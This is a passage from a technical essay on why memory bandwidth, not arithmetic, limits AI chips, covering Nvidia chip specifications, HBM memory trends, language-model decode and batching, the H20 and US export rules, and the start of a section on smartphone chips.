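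| P100 | 2016 | 11 | 21 | 0.73 | 15 | 29 |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 125 | 0.90 | 18 | 139 |
| A100 | 2020 | 20 | 312 | 1.56 | 13 | 200 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 989 | 3.35 | 20 | 295 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 80 | 2,500 | 8 | 10 | 313 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 130 | 4,000 | 22 | 6 | 182 |

Most of the throughput figures come from Epoch AI's hardware database, and the H100 and Blackwell Ultra bandwidths come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. The other figures, including all of Rubin's, are Nvidia's own specifications. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia started shipping Rubin only recently and had recorded no sales of it by the end of July 2026.

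The last two columns show machine balance at 16 and 32 bits. At 16 bits, the balance rose tenfold between 2016 and 2022, with the largest jump in a single year, from the P100 to the V100. It then stayed almost level until Blackwell Ultra and falls with Rubin. At 32 bits, the balance was somewhat above its 2012 value for the V100 and H100 but is now well below it.

Nvidia can also change the balance between arithmetic and bandwidth without designing a new processor. The H200 of 2024 has the same arithmetic throughput as the H100 but a bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s, which lowers the number of 16-bit operations per byte from 295 to 206. Customers had a reason to want more bandwidth. Patel and Nishball (2024) calculated in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* that the older A100 had been better value than the H100 for running trained AI models, because the H100 cost far more but offered relatively little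 extra bandwidth.

### Matrix units and smaller numbers

Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* explains that matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in AI programs. An ordinary arithmetic unit multiplies two numbers and adds a third, so it reads three numbers for every two calculations. A matrix unit of the V100, which Nvidia calls a tensor core, multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices and adds a third. It reads 48 numbers and does 64 multiplications and 64 additions in one step. Ordinary units would read 192 numbers for the same work. The matrix unit also needs far fewer instructions, so it saves energy in the same way as video compression circuits.

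Smaller number formats make the units themselves smaller. The area of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles, so a designer can fit several 16-bit multipliers in the space of one 32-bit multiplier. The H100 shows how much each change contributes:

| Units and format | Trillion FLOP/s | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary units, 32-bit | 67 | – |
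| Matrix units, 19-bit | 495 | 7.4× |
| Matrix units, 16-bit | 989 | 2× |
| Matrix units, 8-bit | 1,979 | 2× |

Most of the 30-fold gain comes from the first step, which shrinks the number format by less than half but moves the arithmetic to the matrix units. The H100's gain is larger than most chips'. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the average chip was 8 times as fast with 16-bit matrix units as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. At the usual rate of progress in 32-bit throughput, a 13-fold gain would take 8.5 years.

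Each of these gains is available only once. Blackwell chips already work on 4-bit numbers, which leaves little room for further halving. The fastest formats are also unsuitable for some programs. Gholami and colleagues found that developers can store a finished model in 4-bit numbers with little loss of accuracy, but that training a model with much less than 16 bits is difficult. When a model with more than about 6.7 billion parameters runs, a few of its intermediate results are around a hundred times as large as the rest. Plain 8-bit integers represent such a wide range badly, so software has to treat the large values separately, as Patel and Singh (2026) describe in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

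Smaller number formats also reduce the number of bytes to move, which FLOP per byte doesn't measure. Nvidia's B200, the first widely sold Blackwell chip, has a memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s.

| B200 format | Trillion FLOP/s | FLOP per byte | Calculations per number fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,250 | 281 | 563 |
| 8-bit | 4,500 | 563 | 563 |
| 4-bit | 9,000 | 1,125 | 563 |

When a program switches from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, the chip can do four times as many calculations per second, and its memory can deliver four times as many numbers per second. The chip's ratio of FLOP to bytes quadruples, but the program is no more memory-bound than before. Storing the numbers in 4 bits but still calculating in 16 makes the program less memory-bound.

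The ratio of calculations to numbers fetched is therefore a fairer measure of how the balance changed. It was 62 for the K20X at 32 bits and 58 for the P100 at 16 bits. With matrix units, it rose to 278 for the V100, 590 for the H100 and 625 for Blackwell Ultra at 16 or 8 bits. Matrix units account for most of the increase. At 4 bits, Blackwell Ultra reaches 938 because Nvidia gave only the 4-bit format an extra 50% throughput.

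### How stacked memory raised bandwidth

The K20X used graphics memory, a fast kind of DRAM in separate packages around the processor. With the P100, Nvidia switched to HBM, which stacks several DRAM dies (bare chips) and connects them with vertical wires. Each stack sits within millimetres of the processor on a shared base. This short distance makes it practical to give each stack 1,024 data connections, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module.

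Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, list the maximum pin speed, bandwidth and capacity of a stack for each generation. (Patterson is the same computer scientist who compared latency and bandwidth in 2004.)

| Generation | Year | Data pins | Gigabits per second per pin | GB/s per stack | Capacity (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
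| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 64 |

The bandwidth of a stack rose 16-fold in 13 years, or 24% a year, close to McCalpin's 23% for ordinary servers. HBM gave AI chips much more bandwidth to start with, but its bandwidth has not grown faster than that of other memory. Nvidia got the rest of its increase by adding stacks. The V100 has four, the A100 and H100 have five, and Blackwell and Rubin have eight. Rubin's 22 TB/s requires 2,750 GB/s from each stack, a third more than the table's maximum of 2,048 GB/s. At that maximum, Rubin would have 16.4 TB/s and a 16-bit balance of 244 FLOP per byte, still below the H100's.

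Designers cannot keep adding memory stacks, because each one needs a stretch of the processor's edge for its connections. Smaller transistors fit more arithmetic units in a die's area but do not lengthen its edge. The equipment that prints the circuits also limits a die to about 800 square millimetres. A Blackwell chip combines two large dies in one package, which provides more edge for memory but also doubles the area for arithmetic.

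Ma and Patterson suggest placing memory directly on top of the processor, so that the connections can use its whole surface. Such a stack is harder to cool, so they propose running the processor slowly to limit the heat. This does little to slow a memory-bound program.

HBM also uses less energy per byte transferred than ordinary memory. Ma and Patterson estimate that an HBM4 stack delivers 41 GB/s per watt, compared with 4 GB/s per watt for a DDR5 module, the kind in current PCs and servers. Eight HBM4 stacks still draw about 320 watts. Latency has not improved from one generation of Nvidia chips to the next, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*.

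### Three measurements of the gap

Three studies compared growth in arithmetic speed and bandwidth, and their results differ widely. The annual rates and doubling times below are calculated from the published figures.

| Study | Period | Arithmetic counted | Arithmetic per year | Bandwidth per year | Gap doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues | about 20 years from 1998 | Best available format | 73% | 26% | 2.2 years |
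| Epoch AI | 2010–2023 | 32-bit, ordinary units | 35% | 18% | 5.2 years |
| Ma and Patterson | 2012–2022 | 64-bit | 55% | 33% | 4.5 years |

Gholami and colleagues found that peak throughput tripled every two years, while DRAM bandwidth grew 1.6-fold in the same interval. Over 20 years, throughput rose about 60,000-fold, DRAM bandwidth about 100-fold and bandwidth between chips 30-fold. They compared a modern AI chip with a computer that used the R10000, a general-purpose processor on which researchers had trained an early neural network in 1998. The 60,000-fold increase therefore includes the switches to specialised processors and smaller number formats. They estimated that 16-bit arithmetic alone accounted for a more than tenfold gain. Without a tenfold gain, the gap between throughput and DRAM bandwidth would have grown 60-fold instead of 600-fold, doubling every 3.4 years.

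Epoch AI avoided this problem by comparing like with like. It fitted trends to 47 chips that researchers had used for machine learning and found that 32-bit throughput doubled every 2.3 years and bandwidth every 4.1 years, with a 90% range of 3 to 5 years for bandwidth. Combining the extremes of the throughput and bandwidth ranges gives a doubling time for the gap of 3.6 to almost 20 years. The sample also included gaming cards without HBM, such as AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, which probably lowered the measured growth in bandwidth. Among Nvidia's top data-centre chips, 32-bit throughput rose 17-fold from the K20X to the H100 and bandwidth rose 13-fold, so the gap hardly grew.

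Ma and Patterson reported that the 64-bit throughput of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their bandwidth rose 17-fold. Comparing only 64-bit throughput does not remove the effect of matrix units, because the A100 and H100 have matrix units for 64-bit numbers too. The K20X could do 1.3 trillion 64-bit FLOP/s. The H100 can do 67 trillion with its matrix units, 51 times as many, and 34 trillion without them, 26 times as many.

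They expected the gap to keep widening, but it has since shrunk for 64-bit arithmetic. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers but AI programs don't, so Nvidia gave this format less of the chip. The B200 does about 40 trillion 64-bit FLOP/s, and Blackwell Ultra does just over 1 trillion.

The choice of number format matters more than the choice of study. The next table compares the K20X of 2012 with the Blackwell Ultra of 2025 in five ways, always using 32-bit numbers for the K20X.

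| Format in 2025 | Memory measured in | Growth in arithmetic | Growth in memory speed | Growth in gap | Gap doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary units | Bytes | 21× | 32× | 0.6× | – |
| 16-bit, matrix units | Bytes | 640× | 32× | 20× | 3.0 years |
| 4-bit, matrix units | Bytes | 3,800× | 32× | 120× | 1.9 years |
| 16-bit, matrix units | Numbers | 640× | 64× | 10× | 3.9 years |
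| 4-bit, matrix units | Numbers | 3,800× | 256× | 15× | 3.3 years |

The last two rows are the most realistic for AI programs, and they imply that the gap grew 10- to 15-fold in 13 years. The first row describes a program that hardly anyone would run on an AI chip, and the third includes the extra calculations of the 4-bit format but not the bytes it saves.

The choice of numerical precision also affects the comparison between Blackwell Ultra and its successor, Rubin. At 16 bits, arithmetic speed rises 1.6-fold and bandwidth 2.75-fold, so the gap shrinks. At 4 bits, Nvidia quotes 50,000 trillion FLOP/s for running models on Rubin, 3.3 times the figure for Blackwell Ultra, so the gap grows slightly.

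### Why memory costs more

Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM rose 1.35-fold between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. By 2025, the price of DDR4, an older type of ordinary DRAM, had fallen to 54% of its 2022 level per gigabyte and 45% per unit of bandwidth. All memory prices surged in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect the two trends to keep diverging in the long run.

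They attribute the rise to taller stacks and denser dies, which are harder to make. In a simplified example, if each die in a stack has a 99% chance of working after assembly, and one bad die ruins the stack, then 96% of 4-die stacks work but only 85% of 16-die stacks do. The manufacturer has to recover the cost of the failed stacks, each containing up to 15 good dies.

Arithmetic has become cheaper over the same years. Epoch AI found that 32-bit throughput per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for AI chips. If that trend continued after 2023, a unit of arithmetic cost about half as much in 2025 as in 2023, and bandwidth became about 2.6 times as expensive relative to arithmetic over those two years. The comparison is rough because the price of an AI chip includes its memory.

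DRAM dies are also gaining capacity more slowly. Eight-gigabit dies appeared in 2014, and Ma and Patterson write that a fourfold increase will take more than ten years, whereas earlier ones took three to six. Annual growth has thus fallen from 26–59% to under 15%. A DRAM cell's capacitor has to hold enough charge for the chip to detect, so manufacturers can shrink its footprint only by making it taller and thinner, which has become very difficult.

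Nor can designers easily avoid DRAM by putting more SRAM on the processor, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. TSMC, the company that makes Nvidia's AI processors, gives these areas for its smallest standard cell:

| TSMC generation | Area of one SRAM cell (square micrometres) |
|---|---|
| 7-nanometre | 0.027 |
| 5-nanometre | 0.021 |
| 3-nanometre (main version) | 0.021 |

Between the last two generations, TSMC's logic circuits became about 1.6 times as dense while the SRAM cell stayed the same size. At 0.021 square micrometres per bit, a gigabyte of SRAM takes up 168 square millimetres, not counting the wiring and control circuits. The largest possible die, filled with SRAM, could therefore hold less than 5 GB, while Blackwell Ultra has over 250 GB of HBM.

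Two companies, Cerebras and Groq, nevertheless designed AI chips that relied entirely on SRAM. Cerebras made its chip from a whole silicon wafer to fit enough SRAM. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew both designs, and that both companies had to add external DRAM.

### Total bandwidth and what buyers pay

A company that needs more bandwidth than one chip provides can buy more chips, which increases bandwidth and arithmetic by the same proportion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, found that the number of chips in leading systems and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2025.

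Worldwide totals provide the best argument against a worsening shortage of bandwidth. Epoch AI estimated that all AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, and that this total grew 4.1-fold a year (90% range 4.0 to 4.5), while total computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year. To calculate total bandwidth, it multiplied each chip's quarterly shipments by that chip's bandwidth. The main difficulty was separating H100 and H200 sales, which Nvidia reports together, so Epoch AI estimated the share of each from press reports and company statements.

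Individual AI chips do not show bandwidth growing faster than arithmetic since 2022, although these two rates suggest that it has across the world's AI chips. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, based on peak 8-bit throughput. An A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100.

| Chip | Bandwidth (TB/s) | H100-equivalents | TB/s per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB version) | 2.04 | 0.32 | 6.5 |
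| H100 | 3.35 | 1 | 3.4 |
| H200 | 4.8 | 1 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 8 | 2.27 | 3.5 |

In early 2022, nearly all of Nvidia's AI shipments were A100s, which have 6.5 TB/s of memory bandwidth per H100-equivalent of 8-bit arithmetic. By early 2026, the worldwide total of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Their total bandwidth of 70 million TB/s is at most 4.7 TB/s per H100-equivalent, so bandwidth per unit of 8-bit arithmetic has probably fallen since 2022. The two growth rates most likely differ because they cover different dates or start from different totals, but they do show that total bandwidth has grown several-fold a year, far faster than the bandwidth of any single chip.

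Buyers have paid heavily for this. Epoch AI estimated how much Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on the parts of their AI chips.

| Component | Share of spending, early 2024 | Share of spending, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% |
| Processor dies | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

Total spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. The arithmetic silicon now costs about a fifth as much as the HBM. The shares of spending are uncertain, and HBM's share might not have risen if every cost estimate were off in the least favourable direction.

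Part of the rise reflects higher prices rather than more memory. Spending on HBM relative to all other parts rose 1.57-fold in those seven quarters. At the rate Ma and Patterson report, HBM prices would have risen 1.3-fold in that time. If other prices had stayed constant, the amount of memory relative to other parts would have grown by about 20%.

Chip designers could not fully remove the limit by spending more either, because AI chips already used more than 90% of the world's HBM output in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* concluded that HBM and packaging had restricted production more than processor dies. Designers could get more dies by outbidding phone makers and other customers, but more HBM required new factories. Epoch AI expects processor dies to become a more serious limit in the next few years, as Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre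 generation.

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the amount of new capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Because these figures count only arithmetic, Li proposed an index that also includes memory and communication between chips in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). Li reported in November 2026 that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit throughput had grown 2.6-fold. The index covers more than bandwidth, so it does not measure how far memory alone has caught up. But tracking only FLOP/s would have underestimated that year's growth in useful capacity, whereas earlier forecasts based on arithmetic speed usually overestimated growth.

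## Generating text with a language model: when bandwidth sets the speed

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch from memory the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set by training. Nvidia's H100 can do enough arithmetic to generate about 14,000 tokens a second with a model of 70 billion weights, but its memory can deliver those weights only 48 times a second. Companies narrow this 300-fold gap by serving many users at once. The gap also weakened US export rules that limited only arithmetic speed. Nvidia could still sell China a chip that had 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but generated text slightly faster for a single user.

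### Prefill and decode

Generating an answer takes two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for every token. In decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. For each token, it uses each weight for a single multiplication and addition. The chip's SRAM is far too small to hold the whole model, so the chip has to fetch all the weights again for the next token. With 8-bit weights, decode does two calculations per byte, so it is memory-bound, like a dot product.

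Each new token also depends on all the earlier text, through an operation called attention. Every earlier token has two lists of numbers in each layer of the model, a key and a value. Attention compares the current token with the keys and then combines the values according to how well the keys match. Keys and values do not change once the program has calculated them, so it keeps them in memory. This store is the key-value cache, and its size in bytes is

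2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number.

The factor of 2 is there because the cache stores both keys and values. Heads are copies of the attention operation that run side by side. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, so at 16 bits per number every token adds about 328,000 bytes to the cache. Patel and Singh give the cache size as 1.3 GB for a text of 4,096 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 131,072.

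Gholami and colleagues compared the two ways of processing text by timing three models on an Intel server processor. BERT-Base and BERT-Large, two older Google models, process a whole text at once, as in prefill. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generates text token by token. GPT-2 and BERT-Base have nearly the same design and need about the same total arithmetic, but GPT-2 took significantly longer at every text length. It was slower even than BERT-Large, which does more arithmetic. GPT-2 was slower because it moved orders of magnitude more data to and from memory. The researchers processed one text at a time and noted that long prompts or many simultaneous texts could change the result. AI chips have a higher machine balance than general-purpose processors, so the slowdown for a single text is probably larger on them.

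### One user on an H100

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. If it has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, they take up 70 GB and just fit in the H100's 80 GB of memory. The chip's 8-bit throughput is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Nvidia lists twice that, 3,958 trillion, but according to a footnote in its datasheet, that figure assumes sparsity, a technique for skipping weights that are zero.

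| | Memory | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Work per token | 70 billion bytes | 140 billion operations |
| Peak rate per second | 3.35 trillion bytes | 1,979 trillion operations |
| Time per token | 20.9 milliseconds | 0.071 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second | 48 | 14,100 |

Reading from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, so one user gets at most 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic units are busy 0.3% of the time. A forecast based on peak arithmetic throughput would be too high by a factor of 295. A chip with ten times the arithmetic throughput and the same memory bandwidth would still generate at most 48 tokens a second.

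Arithmetic limits how fast the chip can process the prompt. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs 140 trillion operations, which take 71 milliseconds, while fetching the weights once takes 21 milliseconds. An answer of the same length takes 21 seconds. These times are minimums, because they leave out the key-value cache and assume the chip reaches its peak rates.

### Serving many users together

A speed of 48 tokens a second is several times faster than most people read, but an expensive chip is serving only one person. Providers therefore use batching, generating the next token for many users in the same step. The chip fetches each weight once and applies it to every user's text. If the weights were the only data the chip had to fetch, the total speed would rise in proportion to the number of users until it reached the arithmetic limit at 295 users.

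The key-value cache prevents this, because every user has a different one. On a single H100, the weights leave 10 GB free, enough for the 16-bit caches of seven users with texts of 4,096 tokens each. Together they get about 300 tokens a second, 2% of the arithmetic limit.

Providers can spread the model over several chips to make room for more caches. The table shows a server with eight H100s, which has 640 GB of memory and a total bandwidth of 26.8 TB/s. The table does not include the time the chips take to exchange results.

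| Users | Data read per step (GB) | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second | Total if there were no caches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 376 | 376 | 383 |
| 8 | 81 | 332 | 2,700 | 3,100 |
| 64 | 156 | 172 | 11,000 | 24,500 |
| 424 | 639 | 42 | 17,800 | 113,000 |

With 424 users, the memory is full. Batching has raised the total generation speed 47-fold, but the arithmetic units are still idle more than 80% of the time, and each user gets a ninth of the speed a single user would.

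More memory would not close the rest of the gap. Once caches make up nearly all the data read, adding users increases the reading in proportion to the output. Total output therefore cannot exceed the bandwidth divided by the size of one cache, which is 2,500 tokens a second for each H100 at 4,096 tokens of text. In Llama 3 70B, eight attention heads share each key and value, so attention does about 8 calculations per byte read, regardless of the number of users. The H100 could do several hundred in the time it takes to read a byte.

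Longer texts lower the limit further. At 131,072 tokens, the eight-chip server has room for 13 users, who together get about 550 tokens a second.

### The H20 and the export rules

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US limits on chip exports to China, which applied to a chip's total arithmetic throughput and its throughput per unit of area. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported before the launch that one of Nvidia's new chips for China would run language models over 20% faster than the H100. The H20 specifications below are from Tom's Hardware. The H200 has the same arithmetic units as the H100 but more memory, so comparing the two shows the effect of changing memory alone. The lower rows repeat the calculation for the 70-billion-weight model.

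| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit throughput (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 296 | 1,979 |
| Bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Time to process a 1,000-token prompt (seconds) | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Tokens per second for one user, arithmetic limit | 14,100 | 2,100 | 14,100 |
| Tokens per second for one user, bandwidth limit | 48 | 57 | 69 |
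| Users with 4,096-token texts who fit on one chip | 7 | 19 | 52 |
| Total tokens per second for these users | 300 | 800 | 1,800 |

For one user, the H20 is 19% faster than the H100 at decode, in line with the early report. But it takes almost seven times as long to process the prompt, so it finishes a whole request sooner only if the prompt is less than about eight times as long as the answer. A user who asks for a short summary of a long document would get it sooner from an H100.

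The bottom row depends on memory capacity as much as on bandwidth. The H200 has 43% more bandwidth than the H100 but generates six times as many tokens in total because it can hold seven times as many caches. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* reports that the H200 rented at a similar hourly rate to the H100, and that its better decode speed kept it selling after Blackwell arrived.

The H20 loses its advantage in large servers. Eight H20s have room for 520 users, but at that load arithmetic limits them to about 17,000 tokens a second in total, slightly less than eight H100s produce. The H20 is therefore good for decode with few users per chip but poor for prefill and training.

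US officials began to consider bandwidth in chip export controls in 2025. That April the think tank IFP reported that Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, and proposed adding memory bandwidth to the export criteria. Nvidia disclosed the same month that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its bandwidth to other chips, or a combination of the two. In July the government signalled that it might allow H20 sales, according to Fortune (2025). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security included a memory bandwidth limit in a published rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under this rule, chips with a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s and a "total processing performance" below 21,000 get case-by-case review instead of a likely refusal. The second measure multiplies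 throughput in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits per operation, which gives 15,832 for the H200. The rule therefore added bandwidth to the criteria while making exports easier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies again sets its threshold in total arithmetic.

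The choice of measure also affects estimates of what such exports are worth. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argued against selling H200s to China partly because each has over six times the processing power of an H20. That comparison is fair for training, his main concern, but for decode with one user an H200 is only 1.2 times as fast as an H20.

### Mixture-of-experts, long contexts and reasoning

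A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion per token. At 8 bits per weight, an H100 running Mixtral for one user could generate up to 260 tokens a second, compared with 72 for a dense model of the same total size. All the experts still have to stay in memory, because the next token may use different ones.

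Batching helps mixture-of-experts models less. Suppose each layer has 128 experts and uses 4 of them per token, chosen at random. If 32 users each generate one token per step, their 128 selections fall on about 82 different experts. The chip must then fetch 64% of the experts' weights and uses each weight for only 1.6 tokens on average, compared with 32 in a dense model. An H100 reaches its arithmetic limit at 295 tokens per weight. To average that many tokens per expert, a provider would need over 9,000 users in the same step.

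Measurements fit this pattern. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding*, ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, on an H100. In the expert layers, the chip's matrix units ran at less than 16% of capacity until each expert had enough tokens. With 32 users, attention and the experts took up most of the decode time, while the parts of the model that benefit fully from batching took less than 5%.

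Reasoning models generate many intermediate steps before the visible answer. Every token in these steps is a decode token and lengthens the cache. At 48 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take three and a half minutes, so a speed that is ample for reading still causes a serious delay before the answer appears. Long prompts and conversations add arithmetic to prefill and enlarge the cache that the chip must read at every decode step.

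Ma and Patterson list six recent trends in language models and find that five mainly increase the demand for memory. The exception is diffusion, which generates all the tokens at once and then refines them over several rounds. It mainly needs more arithmetic, which chip designers can supply relatively easily.

### Responses on existing chips

Quantisation stores a model in a shorter number format. Moving the example model from 8-bit to 4-bit weights doubles the single-user limit to 96 tokens a second. It also frees 35 GB of memory, so one H100 can serve 33 users instead of 7 and generate about 1,400 tokens a second in total instead of 300. Patel and Singh describe GPTQ, a method that compresses a model of 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits each within a few hours on graphics processors. Another method, AWQ, protects the small share of weights that affect the output most. Quantisation causes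 some loss of accuracy, which becomes hard to avoid below 4 bits. Companies already use it widely, but decode remains memory-bound for a single user.

Model designers have also made the cache smaller. In older models, such as GPT-3, every attention head has its own keys and values. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, would need a 618 GB cache for 131,072 tokens. That is 14 times as much as Llama 3 70B, in which groups of heads share keys and values. DeepSeek's models compress keys and values together, which makes the cache about a tenth of the size it would be in the older design. Patel and Singh interpret these changes as a response to hardware, since each design gives up some simplicity to save bandwidth.

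A third software method, speculative decoding, lets the large model produce more than one token per step. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If each pass yields three correct tokens on average, the 48-token limit rises to almost 144, before accounting for the time the small model takes. Wrong guesses waste arithmetic, but a chip with few users has plenty of unused arithmetic capacity.

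Providers often run prefill and decode on different servers, so that each group of chips can use batch sizes and settings that suit its phase. This stops long prompts from delaying other users' answers, but the prefill servers have to send the cache to the decode servers over a network. At 400 gigabits per second, the rate SemiAnalysis lists for each H100, a 1.3 GB cache takes 27 milliseconds and a 42.9 GB cache takes 0.9 seconds. Decode still depends on bandwidth just as much, but a company can buy chips for prefill based on their arithmetic speed and chips for decode based on their memory.

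Together, such methods can lower costs faster than either hardware trend alone would. Nvidia quotes SemiAnalysis measurements from April 2026 for GPT-OSS-120B, which put the cost per million tokens at $0.09 on an H100 and $0.02 on a B200. The B200 has 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth and 2.3 times its 8-bit throughput, but the H100's cost per token was 4.5 times the B200's. A forecast based only on bandwidth would therefore have overestimated the B200's cost. The two tests used different software and slightly different speeds per user, so the hardware alone does not explain the difference.

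### Chips with a different kind of memory

Start-ups such as Etched and d-Matrix design chips only for transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Ma and Patterson wrote in January 2026 that no graphics processor or Google TPU had yet been designed solely to run language models. Specialising the arithmetic units does little to speed up decode, so the more important differences between chips are in memory.

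Patel and Singh count the SRAM-based chips from Groq and Cerebras among the specialised chips in production in 2026. These chips relieve the bandwidth limit and can generate text very fast for one user, but each has far less memory capacity. The 70 GB example model would fill at least 15 dies of the largest possible size, with no space left for arithmetic or caches. Spreading a model over many chips creates another limit, because the chips have to exchange small messages for every token. For such messages, the delay on each connection matters more than its bandwidth. Ma and Patterson therefore recommend networks with fewer steps between chips. They also suggest that a chip could continue with an earlier result when a message arrives late, if the answer remains good enough.

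High-bandwidth flash stacks the memory used in solid-state drives the way HBM stacks DRAM. SanDisk proposed it, and SK Hynix later joined its development. Ma and Patterson compare rough figures for one stack of each.

| | High-bandwidth flash | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (GB) | 512 | 48 |
| Read bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,638 | 1,638 |
| Power (watts) | under 80 | 40 |
| Read latency (nanoseconds) | thousands | 10–100 |
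| Smallest read (bytes) | 4,096 | 32 |

The flash stack holds ten times as much data but delivers it no faster. Reading all 512 GB takes 0.3 seconds, so a dense model that filled the stack would generate only about three tokens a second for one user. Flash suits mixture-of-experts models much better, since they need a lot of capacity but read only a small part of it for each token. By Little's law, sustaining that bandwidth at a latency of 1,000 nanoseconds requires 1.6 million bytes in flight, or 400 of the smallest reads. That is feasible for weights, which the program reads in large blocks. But flash wears out with repeated writing, so the key-value cache has to stay in DRAM. Ma and Patterson treated flash stacks as a research direction.

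Putting processors inside or under the memory can ease the bandwidth limit directly. Circuits on the DRAM die can get 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, but software has to split the model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely interact, which means over a thousand pieces for the 70 GB example. Ma and Patterson prefer their proposal to stack memory on a separate processor die. This gives 2 to 5 times the usual bandwidth per watt and allows pieces of 16 to 32 GB, so about five would be enough. The simplest version puts arithmetic units in the base die of an ordinary HBM stack, which cuts power by a factor of two to three but leaves the stack's bandwidth unchanged.

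Yoon and colleagues, most of whom work for the HBM maker SK Hynix, designed a system of this kind. They removed the central processor and connected 16 HBM stacks, each with arithmetic units in its base. The total bandwidth is 44 TB/s, twice that of Nvidia's Rubin, although each stack is no faster. In their model, the system decodes up to 4.65 times as fast as competing designs. As of late 2026 it had only been modelled, and building it would require twice as many HBM stacks per package as Rubin has.

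## Smartphones: where the extra transistors went

A smartphone runs on a system on a chip, a single piece of silicon with processor cores and circuits for graphics, photographs, video, security and neural networks. Apple's phone chips grew from 4.3 billion transistors in 2017 to 19 billion in 2023. Because a phone has a small battery and no fan, designers used many of the new transistors for specialised circuits and used part of the gain to extend battery life. Over those six years, the rated speed of Apple's neural unit rose 58-fold, but the memory bandwidth available to it rose by only half.

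### A few watts to spend

Ignore Previous Directions (2025), a newsletter about computer hardware, sorts computers by their power use and puts ordinary phones at around 1.5 watts. These phones' batteries and cooling allow only very short peaks above a couple of watts. Expensive phones can briefly draw as much as a thin laptop, around 15 watts. A typical phone battery holds about 13 watt-hours, which would last almost nine hours at 1.5 watts but only 52 minutes at 15 watts.

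Heat slows a phone down long before the battery is empty. PhoneArena's *Phone Performance Test Results* gives two scores for a 20-minute graphics test, one from the start and one from after the device has heated up. The iPhone 18 Pro Max's score falls from 3,850 to 2,443, a loss of 37%. The 13-inch iPad Pro of 2025 starts slightly higher, at 4,013, but loses 13%, largely because a tablet has more surface to shed heat.

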